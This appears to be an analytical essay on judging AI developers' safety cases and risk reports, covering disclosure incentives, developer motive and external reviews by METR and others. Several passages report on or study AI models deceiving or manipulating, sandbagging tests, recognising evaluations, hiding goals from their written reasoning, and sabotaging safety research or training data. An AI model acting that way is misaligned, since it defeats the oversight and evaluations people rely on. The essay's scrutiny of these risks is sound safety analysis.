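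None of these firms has a good motive. The firm with a score of 25 publishes only because readers would otherwise assume its score was 10. Publication alone is therefore weak evidence of candour. Silence is also weak evidence of bad faith, since a firm with a score of 15 might be silent because publishing is too expensive. Anthropic's rivals, which have not published regular risk reports on all their models, could have higher publishing costs, lower scores or both.

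### Why silence often goes unpunished

The argument also assumes that readers know what evidence a firm has. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Neither assumption fits AI very well, because a developer that reports no results from a test of whether its model can deceive people may have hidden them or may never have run the test.

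Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, showed that under this kind of uncertainty firms disclose only part of what they know. In the earlier example, scores were evenly spread and publishing cost nothing. If a quarter of firms also have no evidence about their own safety and can't prove that they have none, then in equilibrium firms with evidence publish it only if their score is above about 33. Half of all firms publish, a quarter are silent because they have no evidence, and a quarter are silent because their scores are low. The firms without evidence average 50 and those withholding it average about 17, so readers estimate a silent firm's score at about 33. A firm with a score of 5 therefore gains about 28 points by staying silent.

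A developer concerned about its image could avoid tests that might produce bad results. It would then have no result to hide, and readers may give it the benefit of the doubt. A public commitment to run a named test and report the result removes that excuse, because readers will know if the developer chose not to report one.

Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer then assumes that each missing fact is no better than the worst fact reported. Someone who reads only the summary of a safety case should assume much the same about the points it omits, unless the authors had a reason to choose the summary's points differently.

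Real readers are often less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* reports laboratory experiments in which people disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was less so. Recipients were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback about their mistakes. Readers of safety cases rarely get such feedback, so a developer that publishes nothing may not face the suspicion that would push it to publish.

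Some good firms also disclose nothing. Bond and Zeng (2018) describe research in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while restaurants with slightly lower ratings did so to stand out from worse ones. They argue that silence can also be the safest choice for a firm that does not know what its audience wants to hear. A developer has the same problem if its model turns out to be very good at hacking, because investors might welcome the news and regulators might be alarmed.

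### Indicators of a developer's motive

Publication alone reveals little about motive, so readers have to look at what a developer published and when. An indicator is useful if it is considerably more likely under one motive than under another. The table lists six indicators, the motives each one suggests, and another, sometimes less flattering, reason a developer might show it.

| Indicator | Motives it favours | Another explanation |
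|---|---|---|
| Damaging facts that outsiders could not have found | Accountability | The developer wants a reputation for candour, or expects a leak |
| A commitment to publish, made before the results were known | Accountability, self-discipline | It expected good results, or a law was on its way |
| A stated decision that the case could have stopped | Self-discipline | Managers had already made up their minds |
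| Timing | Accountability if early enough for outsiders to object; influencing or pre-empting regulation if just before a vote; reassurance if just before a share sale | The document happened to be ready then |
| Tests that others can repeat | Setting a standard, getting criticism | The developer wants rivals judged by tests its own models pass |
| Changes made in response to criticism | Getting criticism, accountability | It accepted only the cheap suggestions |

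Damaging facts are probably the best evidence of the six, but they are not proof. Smith notes that managers of ordinary companies disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if they delay telling investors. Anthropic could have wanted such a reputation when it revealed that contractors had used its models without weapons filters. The disclosure is still evidence of candour, because a company that cared only about its image would have been more tempted to keep quiet.

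The weight an admission deserves also depends on how much it could harm the developer. Admitting that a round of tests finished three days late does the developer almost no harm, and may make the rest of the document more believable. Readers should give more weight to a fact that undermines the document's own conclusion, or that a lawyer would have wanted to remove.

A developer's promise to publish test results counts for more when the developer knew less about the results at the time. A company that has already seen them is only announcing what it has decided to disclose. The promise should also name the tests, because a developer that promises only "a report" can still choose which problems to test for.

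A document gives some evidence of the developer's motive if it names a decision, who would make it, and what result would have changed it. A developer can use a safety case to discipline itself only if the decision could be "no".

Timing is the indicator most likely to point to a political or commercial motive, but it is also the easiest to misread. A bill or share sale is nearly always approaching, so almost any publication date will look suspicious to someone. The evidence is stronger if the developer brought publication forward, delayed it or broke a regular schedule to coincide with such an event.

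Repeatable tests and good responses to criticism both depend on outsiders, who can run a published test on other models or compare a revised document with the original. But an image-conscious developer can publish a test that its model passes easily, or fix a badly worded paragraph and ignore an objection to the document's conclusion. Judging the motive therefore depends on whether the test could have embarrassed the company and whether accepting the criticism had any downside for it.

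### A worked example

Readers can combine indicators using Bayes' rule, which determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In an invented example, 100 developers are candid and 100 are image-conscious, so a reader who knows nothing about a particular developer thinks it equally likely to be either.

Suppose there are equal numbers of candid and image-conscious developers, and that 30 of the candid ones but only 10 of the image-conscious ones would publish a damaging fact that outsiders could not have found. A candid developer is then three times as likely to disclose such a fact. Since 30 of the 40 developers that disclose are candid, a reader who sees such a disclosure should raise the probability that the developer is candid from 50% to 75%.

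The reader then notices that the developer has redacted the evidence for an important claim. Suppose that candid developers do this with probability 0.5 and image-conscious ones with probability 0.7. Then 15 of the 30 candid developers would redact the evidence, and so would 7 of the 10 image-conscious ones. Of these 22 developers, 15 are candid, or about 68%.

The same calculation is shorter using odds. The reader starts at 1 to 1, multiplies by 3 for the disclosure and by 0.5/0.7 for the redaction, and gets about 2.1 to 1. The redaction changes the result only a little because candid developers also have good reasons to redact.

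An outside reviewer can help set the second ratio. METR's (2026) review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report assessed Anthropic's redactions on criteria including their scope and whether METR agreed with the reasons given for them. If a trusted reviewer has read the redacted text and thinks any responsible developer would have removed it, the two probabilities are about equal and the estimate stays at 75%. If the reviewer says the redactions hide doubts about the conclusion, the estimate should fall well below 68%.

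### Limits of the calculation

Nobody has measured how often candid developers disclose damaging facts, and the answer depends heavily on the guess. If such a disclosure were only 1.5 times as likely from a candid developer as from one that is not, the probability of candour would be 60% after the first step and 52% after the second. Even with the original ratios, a reader who started with a 20% probability would end at 35%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same report and still disagree about the company.

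The calculation also treats the disclosure and the redaction as independent evidence. If the same lawyer decided on both, or if the company redacted details of the incident it disclosed, they overlap, and simply multiplying the ratios would be a mistake.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problems on a different question in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They considered using likelihood ratios to express how strongly Google DeepMind's test results supported its claims about what Gemini 2.5 Pro could do, but decided against publishing numbers because the likelihoods were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who tried the method found that it helped them examine the evidence from different angles, but they could make little use of the results. A figure for a company's candour deserves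 even less confidence than a figure for the strength of these test results.

Motives are also mixed. The 68% is the probability that a developer belongs to one of two groups, but managers may want both accountability and good publicity from the same document, and different managers may want different things. It often makes more sense to ask why the company made a single choice, such as including one incident or leaving out another.

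Finally, developers can learn what readers look for. If image-conscious developers started to disclose damaging facts as often as candid developers do, 30 of each group would disclose them and the estimate would fall from 75% back to 50%, a shift from something like separation to pooling. Readers would still learn the facts, which may be worth more than the clue to the motive. Spence's condition suggests that submitting to a review the developer cannot control would remain a useful indicator for longer than confessing. A developer can easily copy a confession if it can choose a harmless one, but such a review remains more dangerous for a developer with something to hide.

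### Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

Barrett and colleagues also provide the best evidence on whether a reader can tell the purpose of the case they reviewed, because they tried and failed. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise they worked from public documents.

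Those documents gave conflicting evidence about the safety case's purpose. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short document describing the model, cites the safety case and states that an experimental version of the model did not reach the company's alert threshold. Google DeepMind's framework allows an external release only after the company has found the assessment of dangerous capabilities acceptable. This suggests that the company used the case to help decide whether to release the model. However, a later version of the framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory and its thresholds illustrative, which makes the case look more like research. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed the deployment decision.

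Each reviewer then listed purposes Google DeepMind might have had. The combined list had 14, including supporting a deployment decision, providing a template for later cases, making its own tests the industry standard, inviting outside feedback, showing a safety-conscious culture, forestalling criticism and heading off regulation. These were guesses to guide the review, not evidence that Google DeepMind had any of these aims, but the length of the list shows how little the document ruled out.

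The indicators narrow the list of possible motives somewhat. Google DeepMind released its tests for others to run, which makes it more likely that it wanted to set a standard or get criticism. It also described some ways its argument might fail. This helps reviewers, but it damages the company much less than an account of a real failure would, and the main result was reassuring. There is no public sign that the company had committed to publishing before it knew how the models would do.

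The paper's timing fits more than one purpose. It appeared in May 2025, after the release of the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and before the June model card that cites it. It came too late to affect that first release but could have informed the wider one. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, so there is little evidence about how the company responds to criticism.

On balance, the document looks most like a contribution to research, meant to offer others a method and perhaps to have them improve it. The motive could still be to head off regulation, but none of the six indicators particularly supports that.

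The uncertainty affected the review. Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision and found important gaps. Some of these, such as the lack of a full description of the system and the people overseeing it, would be less serious if Google DeepMind meant the case only as research. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask at the start what a safety case is for and which decision it should support.

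### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

Anthropic was much clearer about the purpose of its pilot, which Bowman and colleagues called practice. They explained that they had put completeness ahead of speed. The report therefore came too late to stop a release, and they did not claim otherwise. A developer that wanted to look more disciplined than it was could easily have been vaguer about this.

The pilot does better at disclosing damaging facts. Anthropic disclosed that its training had probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning. It also admitted to internal misunderstandings about this that came to light only when METR asked. Both facts weaken an argument that relies partly on the models' inability to hide their reasoning, and outsiders would have struggled to discover either.

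The documents also show how the company responded to criticism. Bowman and colleagues revised the report several times with their reviewers and substantially changed their account of how sabotage might happen. They also credited the work with changes in training, which take more effort than rewording a paragraph.

Other signs of motive are weaker. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's own monitoring and staff, so outsiders could not reproduce it as they can run Google DeepMind's tests. The earlier commitment in Anthropic's policy explains the practice run better than it explains publication. The date is hardly informative either. The report came out a month after California's governor signed SB 53, too late to influence that law, but before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act.

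The indicators mostly point to self-discipline and a wish for criticism as the motives, with some support for accountability. They fit the reasons Anthropic gave, but they do not rule out that it also hoped to impress policymakers or recruits. A company that wanted only to impress them could have left out the dispute with its reviewers and the mistakes in training.

Anthropic's later reports are stronger on prior commitment, because the company promised a sabotage report for each more capable model before it had the results. They also provide more evidence about how Anthropic responds to criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report, then published a second review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It promised a further review if the public version differed enough to affect its opinion. For the second review, it had Anthropic's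 answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Both reviews are public, so readers can check whether Anthropic changed its argument or only its wording.

Other developers could make their motives easier to judge by following Barrett and colleagues' advice before a reviewer has to ask. A safety case could state on its first page which decision it was written for, who would make that decision and when, and what finding would have changed it. A developer publishing to improve its image could write the same page, but it would be making a specific claim that its own staff would know was false.

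## Why should motive matter if the argument can be checked?

Readers can seldom be sure why a developer published a safety case. There is a reasonable argument that they don't need to find out, because whether the reasoning is good doesn't depend on who wrote it or why.

### The objection

Boswell's *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D* records a conversation from May 1784 in which Sir James Johnston said that he ignored the arguments of lawyers who spoke before the House of Commons, because they were paid to speak. Samuel Johnson replied that "argument is argument", and that a listener cannot help taking a good one seriously.

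Applied to safety cases, Johnson's reply becomes an argument in four steps:

1. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough.
2. An argument succeeds if its premises are true and give enough support to its conclusion.
3. The author's motive changes neither the truth of the premises nor the support they give.
4. The author's motive therefore has no bearing on whether a safety case succeeds.

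On this view, dismissing a safety case because the developer wanted good publicity is an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim solely by where it came from. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, says that a claim's history may be informative but doesn't necessarily settle whether the claim is true. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* discusses a related distinction in the philosophy of science between discovering an idea and justifying it. For example, a chemist may guess the structure of a molecule in a dream, but her colleagues will still judge the guess by her experiments.

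Readers can also err in the developer's favour, by accepting a safety case because the developer seems sincere. The people who assumed the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" may have been sincere, but their safety case was still bad.

### One claim to check and one to trust

Readers can check some of what developers publish without knowing the motive behind it. Google DeepMind's scheming safety case depends on the claim that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops less skilled humans from doing so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives two counterexamples from public records. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August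 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code, sent more than four million unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, people working under ordinary controls caused the damage without any stealth.

Google DeepMind could answer that these were accidents, and that someone planning such harm would also have to hide the plan. It could add that Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Readers can follow this exchange and take a side without knowing why Google DeepMind published.

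Johnson thought this independence applied to argument but not to testimony. If the lawyers had been giving testimony, he said, a listener could disregard it on learning that someone had bought it. Borrowing from Francis Bacon, he compared argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which is equally forceful even if a child shoots it, and testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength. According to LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, attacking a claim's origin is a fallacy only when the origin is irrelevant to the claim. If a developer writes that its staff ran a test and got a certain result, the honesty of whoever is reporting it is plainly relevant.

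When readers can't check a claim, they have to trust the developer's competence as well as its motive. For example, there was a gap in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. Readers had to trust that the filters were running wherever people used the models, and careful reading could not have revealed that they weren't running everywhere. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap either, so even a candid company could have given readers the same false impression.

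### What an author leaves out

Omissions are a harder problem than false statements. A further fact can undermine the conclusion of almost any safety case even if all its premises are true, which can't happen with a strict logical proof. For example, test results may support the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but not if the authors also know that the model recognised the tests and deliberately did badly. Every safety case based on evidence therefore has an unwritten premise that the authors know of nothing else that would overturn it, and readers can only take that on trust.

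An invented example shows how much the unwritten premise can matter. Suppose a safe model never shows a certain dangerous ability in a test, while a dangerous model shows it in half of all tests. A developer publishes five tests, none of which shows the ability. If the developer ran no other tests, a dangerous model would have produced this result only about 3% of the time, and a reader who started with even odds should now be 97% sure the model is safe.

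Now suppose the developer ran ten tests and published only five, all clean. A dangerous model would produce at least five clean results out of ten about 62% of the time, so the same reader should be only 62% sure the model is safe. The developer could publish the same true sentences in both cases. The cases differ in whether its staff wanted readers to see the whole record, which is a matter of motive.

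Premise 1 of the objection is therefore only partly true, because a safety case is an argument with testimony built into it. The amount of testimony varies across the four parts that Buhl and colleagues distinguish:

| Part | What readers can judge for themselves | What they must take on trust | How much motive matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Whether the limit on risk is strict enough | Almost nothing | Very little |
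| Arguments | Whether each step follows, and whether there are public counterexamples | That the authors have not left out an objection they know of | A little |
| Scope | Whether the conditions are clear and cover the dangerous uses | That the company keeps to them | Somewhat |
| Evidence | Whether the tests are relevant, and whether public ones give the same results again | That staff ran the private tests as described and reported the bad results too | A great deal |

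Motive can also help readers decide what to check first. Few readers have time to test every step of a 186-page report. If they suspect that a company wants to reassure investors, they can reasonably start with the most reassuring passages, as long as they then judge those passages on their content.

### How sincere authors go wrong

Authors can also distort a safety case without deliberately hiding anything. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases on this ground. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses the term only for an argument for why a system is safe, and Leveson thinks the trouble starts with that aim. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she warns that "there is always a way to argue that something is safe", whether or not it is. Because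 of confirmation bias, people who set out to prove that a system is safe will concentrate on the evidence that it is, and will interpret doubtful evidence as support.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that aims at an accurate answer from reasoning that aims at a particular answer, and worry that developers writing about their own systems will slip into the second kind. A team might test a model's hacking ability on tasks that happen to be especially hard, see it fail and conclude that it can't hack, even though every sentence the team wrote about the tests would be true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that a team that notices this should switch to an easier task, which gives the model a better chance of showing what it can do.

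Small distortions in the parts of a safety case add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated that if a fragment of a safety case has seven independent components, all of which must hold, 95% confidence in the fragment requires 99.3% confidence in each component. Suppose optimistic authors assign each component 99.3% when the evidence warrants only 95%. They will report 95% confidence in the fragment, although the evidence warrants about 70%. The damage would be smaller if several separate arguments supported the same conclusion, because one could fail without undermining the others.

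Timing can make the bias worse. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that people who write a safety case after a system is finished are under more pressure to show that it is safe. Most AI developers have written theirs at that stage, when admitting a serious flaw would mean withdrawing or reworking an expensive model.

Leveson's own experience suggests that analysts' goals affect what they find. Her group looked for ways an American missile defence system might launch a missile by accident, and was not asked to defend the design. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. But they also used a new method of analysis, so their goal may explain only part of the result.

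Leveson concludes that nobody should certify a system on the basis of an argument that it is safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, consider confirmation bias a credible objection, but they reject criticism that assumes engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. Peter Wilkinson, who helped to regulate North Sea oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform disaster, also accepts Leveson's point about bias in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He says this bias is why British and Australian rules rely on a regulator to challenge each safety case rigorously. He also cites a study in which some companies said that writing a safety case had made them examine their operations systematically for the first time.

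Wilkinson's answer is convincing for oil platforms, where an operator has to satisfy the regulator. It is less convincing for AI, because a developer that publishes voluntarily can choose whether anyone challenges its safety case before release. Outside reviewers can raise some of the objections that a regulator would.

### Pressure to find that a model is not dangerous

Karnofsky has described feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the capabilities that would require the next level of safeguards, and that those safeguards were on track. This pressure is easier to see than confirmation bias. Anthropic's old policy called for safeguards that the company could not realistically build in time, so announcing that a model needed them would have implied a pause or a drastic slowdown. Karnofsky thought this could do the company extreme damage with little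 visible benefit to the public.

He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. He may be right, but people who feel such pressure are badly placed to tell whether they have given in to it. His account also supported a policy change he had led. Still, it is awkward for an insider to volunteer such an account, because it gives outsiders a reason to doubt the company's earlier assessments.

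Anthropic made the promise to discipline itself, but the severity of the promised consequence gave staff a reason to conclude that it did not apply yet. Even a reader who correctly identified this motive would therefore have had no reason to scrutinize Anthropic's claims that a model fell below a threshold less closely.

### Risk reports or safety cases?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, thinks developers should respond to these problems by publishing a different kind of document. His version of a risk report would collect all the important evidence about danger, including incidents, broken commitments, security failures and interviews with employees about what worries them. It would present the strongest arguments on both sides and would not have to state how large the risk is.

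Greenblatt expects writing safety cases to harm researchers' judgement, because their task is to argue that a model is safe. He thinks the harm is worse when everyone knows that the company would very likely carry on even without a good safety case, because the researchers then have no real chance of stopping it but still face pressure to make it look good.

He also gives the best objection to his own proposal, which is that developers should have to show that their systems are safe and should not go ahead if they can't. Evidence about AI risk will probably be sparse, and companies can hide unfavorable evidence or avoid looking for it. If the public expects a safety case, sparse evidence sounds like a reason to pause, because the company can't show that its model is safe. The same evidence sounds like permission to go ahead if the public expects a risk report, because nobody has shown that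 the model is dangerous.

When there is no strong case that a risk is low or that it is high, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic has already been in this position. It activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue well enough that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky said the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

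Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers. But he doubts that insisting on safety cases will achieve this, because he expects developers to write bad ones and doubts that pointing this out will lead to strong action. He also thinks that employees are less likely to look for evidence of danger if their company's main task is to argue for safety. As a compromise, he suggests that developers say openly when they can no longer make a convincing safety case, and perhaps include a safety case in the risk report, along with criticism of it.

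A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that calling the document a risk report would not give its writers enough reason to discuss extreme dangers more than they already do. This is a fair objection to changing the title, but Greenblatt also proposes changing what the writers have to include.

Mowshowitz's objection applies to both kinds of document. Anthropic's current policy often asks for a "strong argument" that a risk is under control. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic itself decides whether the argument is strong. He writes that a company can always produce a safety case that convinces itself if it matters enough to the company. Even readers who trust Anthropic to judge fairly may not want every other developer to judge its own arguments. Mowshowitz admits that the obvious alternative, a government veto, has dangers too, because officials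 could use it to pressure a company for unrelated reasons.

### Predictions and the record since 2025

If Greenblatt is right, developers should volunteer more bad news in risk reports than in safety cases, but if the commenter is right, the label should make no difference.

Anthropic has volunteered bad news in its risk reports. According to Axios, it wrote in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed more willing to manipulate or deceive others than earlier models from Anthropic and other companies when told to pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly. But Google DeepMind also listed several ways its argument might fail, in a document it called a safety case. The reviewers found that document unusually explicit about such doubts, although Google DeepMind did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. The comparison is weak evidence because there are so few documents and the companies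 differ in many other ways.

Anthropic's reports are also an imperfect test of Greenblatt's idea, because each one still defends a conclusion about how large the risk is. Anthropic can therefore report evidence frankly and still reason poorly from it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly in the report on Opus 4.6. But METR found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research in the February Risk Report.

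Karnofsky predicts instead that authors will be more honest when no drastic consequence depends on what they find. Mowshowitz criticizes the new policy but agrees that a report is more likely to be honest and complete if it cannot block a release. The pilot sabotage report fits this prediction, because no decision depended on it and Bowman and colleagues disclosed mistakes that weakened their argument.

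Anthropic's August statement about research speed fits less well. By then the policy no longer implied a pause, but the company still expressed more confidence in public than in private that it was below its threshold. So removing the harshest consequence of crossing a threshold may not remove every temptation to claim to be below it.

If Mowshowitz's objection is right, a company judging its own argument will always find a reason to continue. So far, Anthropic has rated every risk in these reports "low" or "very low". When it raised its misalignment rating in August, it did not slow development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But this record would also be unsurprising if the risks really were low. The decision to keep Model 2 inside the company doesn't prove that a bad assessment can stop a release either, because,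 as Mowshowitz suggests, the model may be specialised for internal work. Readers could test the objection better if Anthropic ever rated one of its own risks as too high, because they could then see whether its managers changed their plans.

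## What have outside reviews found, and what should a reader check?

Few readers can run a developer's private tests or question its staff, but outside reviewers have done some of this work for them. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot in October 2025, and a team of six published a review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case in April 2026. Each time, METR agreed that the risk was low but found fault with Anthropic's argument or with how the company described its position.

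| Document | Reviewers' access and effort | On the risk | On the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot, October 2025 | Full text, written answers and one employee interview, over about ten weeks | Very low | Mostly sound, with three significant issues |
| Opus 4.6 report, February 2026 | Full text, other internal material and METR's own tests | Very low but not negligible | Several weak subclaims |
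| Section on automated research, February 2026 | Text and non-public material | Very low | Evidence inadequate |
| Google DeepMind's scheming case, reviewed April 2026 | Public documents, about four person-months | No rating | Important gaps |
| Section on misalignment, August 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Low | Method questioned |
| Section on automated research, August 2026 | Private version and extensive internal data | Low | Warning threshold plausibly crossed |

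### The pilot review

METR began work on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small team a draft. METR also received an internal team's criticism of the draft and sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment.

METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. For example, it asked whether training had hidden a dangerous ability, whether the model did a lot of reasoning that nobody could read, and whether anyone had seen it deliberately do badly on tests. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

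To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR managed to interview only one, whose account did not differ substantially. If one employee in ten knew of something that contradicted the answers and would say so, an interview with one randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of uncovering it, and METR would need 22 interviews for a 90% chance.

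Follow-up questions were more useful. Anthropic had first called the training pressure on the model's written reasoning negligible, but the questions revealed the misunderstanding and led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. METR had to take other answers on trust, including Anthropic's estimates of how much it had increased the computing power behind each model.

METR classed an issue as significant if it cast real doubt on a claim without threatening the overall conclusion. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. None led METR to reject the conclusion.

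One significant disagreement was over whether Opus 4 could have hidden goals. Anthropic argued that a model would need a strategy to conceal such goals, and that Opus 4 could not devise one without writing down its reasoning. METR replied that training might have taught the model not to mention them, in which case it would need no strategy. METR also thought the model might recognise tests without reasoning about them in words, which would make good results on alignment tests less reassuring. Finally, METR objected that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or tamper with training data. If the company took no precautions, current models might already be able to do either.

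METR also thought Anthropic gave too much weight to an experiment in which auditors examined a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The auditors caught the misbehaviour, but it was so common and odd that METR would have expected them to. The result was therefore weak evidence that they would catch rare or subtle misbehaviour.

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It gave weight to the limited abilities of Opus 4 and to experience with earlier models.

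### The reviews of 2026

When METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it again disagreed mainly about how reliable the alignment tests were. METR knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It accepted Anthropic's rating, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

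METR was more critical of the February section on automated research, where Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and that earlier METR research had shown how badly people judge such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself, which might also be dangerous.

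METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but called the evidence in it "inadequate to establish this", and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only that evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

METR reviewed two sections of the August report in very different ways. For the section on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". In Mowshowitz's summary (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026), the reviewers questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of a much larger investigation with access to internal data. It concluded that the risk was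 low, but also that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because a company sets such a threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a more systematic method, in which six reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a framework from safety engineering. Reviewers using this framework divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, then search each step for "defeaters", doubts that could undermine it.

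Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted any concerns, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. The reviewers then worked together to identify ways the model might cause severe harm, compared these with Google DeepMind's account, and weighed the test results. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends.

The reviewers objected mainly to the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, citing the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures as counterexamples. Google DeepMind had labelled its support for part of this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees.

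The reviewers also found the test results to be moderately good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth of top humans on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed. The results were only weak evidence for the broader claim that mattered, that the model would lack such stealth in real use, where it might have other tools and more background information. The reviewers drew the same distinction for situational awareness.

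The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment:

- The tests could not rule out that the model had deliberately done badly, and tests of behaviour alone are too weak a basis for such a serious decision.
- Google DeepMind compared oversight of AI with oversight of employees, but AI works faster, produces more than people can read, and may make the same mistake in many places at once. The people checking it also get tired and come to trust it too much.
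- Testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation that builds and runs it, which aviation and nuclear power both require.

Google DeepMind gave the reviewers little help beyond clarifying its main claim, so they spent much of their time reconstructing material the company may already have had, such as a hazard analysis. They had to choose their own definition of severe harm. They were unsure of the case's purpose and could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They wrote that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information.

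Google DeepMind may have had unpublished information that would fill some of the gaps the reviewers found. They attributed the shortcomings more to the state of the field than to the company. Their review came out almost a year after the safety case, too late to affect the model's release.

### What METR's agreement is worth

METR's criticism shows that it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic sends it. Its agreement is evidence that these particular models were not very dangerous, but poor evidence that Anthropic's arguments were good enough to rely on. For the two February reports, METR was confident partly because of facts that the reports did not contain.

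Some of those facts, such as the weeks of safe public use, did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR's verdict on Opus 4.6 therefore supports Anthropic's rating in hindsight, but it is less useful for judging whether Anthropic had enough evidence at the time.

The same reasons will also be less convincing for later models. Opus 4's limited abilities reassured METR in 2025, but each new generation can do more. A few weeks without apparent problems are also weaker evidence of safety if a model can tell when people are watching it.

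Readers also should not count each review as a separate confirmation. The same organisation carried them out, with overlapping staff and methods, so if it underestimates a certain danger once, it may do so every time. It would be useful to know whether a second team with the same access would reach the same verdicts. The review of Google DeepMind's case can't show this, because it covered a different company's model, relied only on public documents and did not rate the risk.

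### Who controls what reviewers publish

A developer can influence a review by vetoing it, editing it, cutting passages or delaying it. The terms have changed considerably since the pilot:

| Review or arrangement | Developer's control over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic made no changes |
| METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic could edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
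| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact | No redactions, minor changes to wording |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | METR published two critical documents in November, with heavy cuts to one |
| Assessors inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | Too early to say |

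Readers can easily miss that a developer may have the right to edit an outside reviewer's summary. METR (2026) drafted a summary for the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, and Anthropic could then change it. METR's assessment also relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one staff member. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. It was not paid, which removes one reason to please Anthropic, but Anthropic still controlled most of the evidence.

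In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees employee-like access, with more access and broader rights to publish than the other evaluators it works with. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could not veto what they published. EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, noted that it could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

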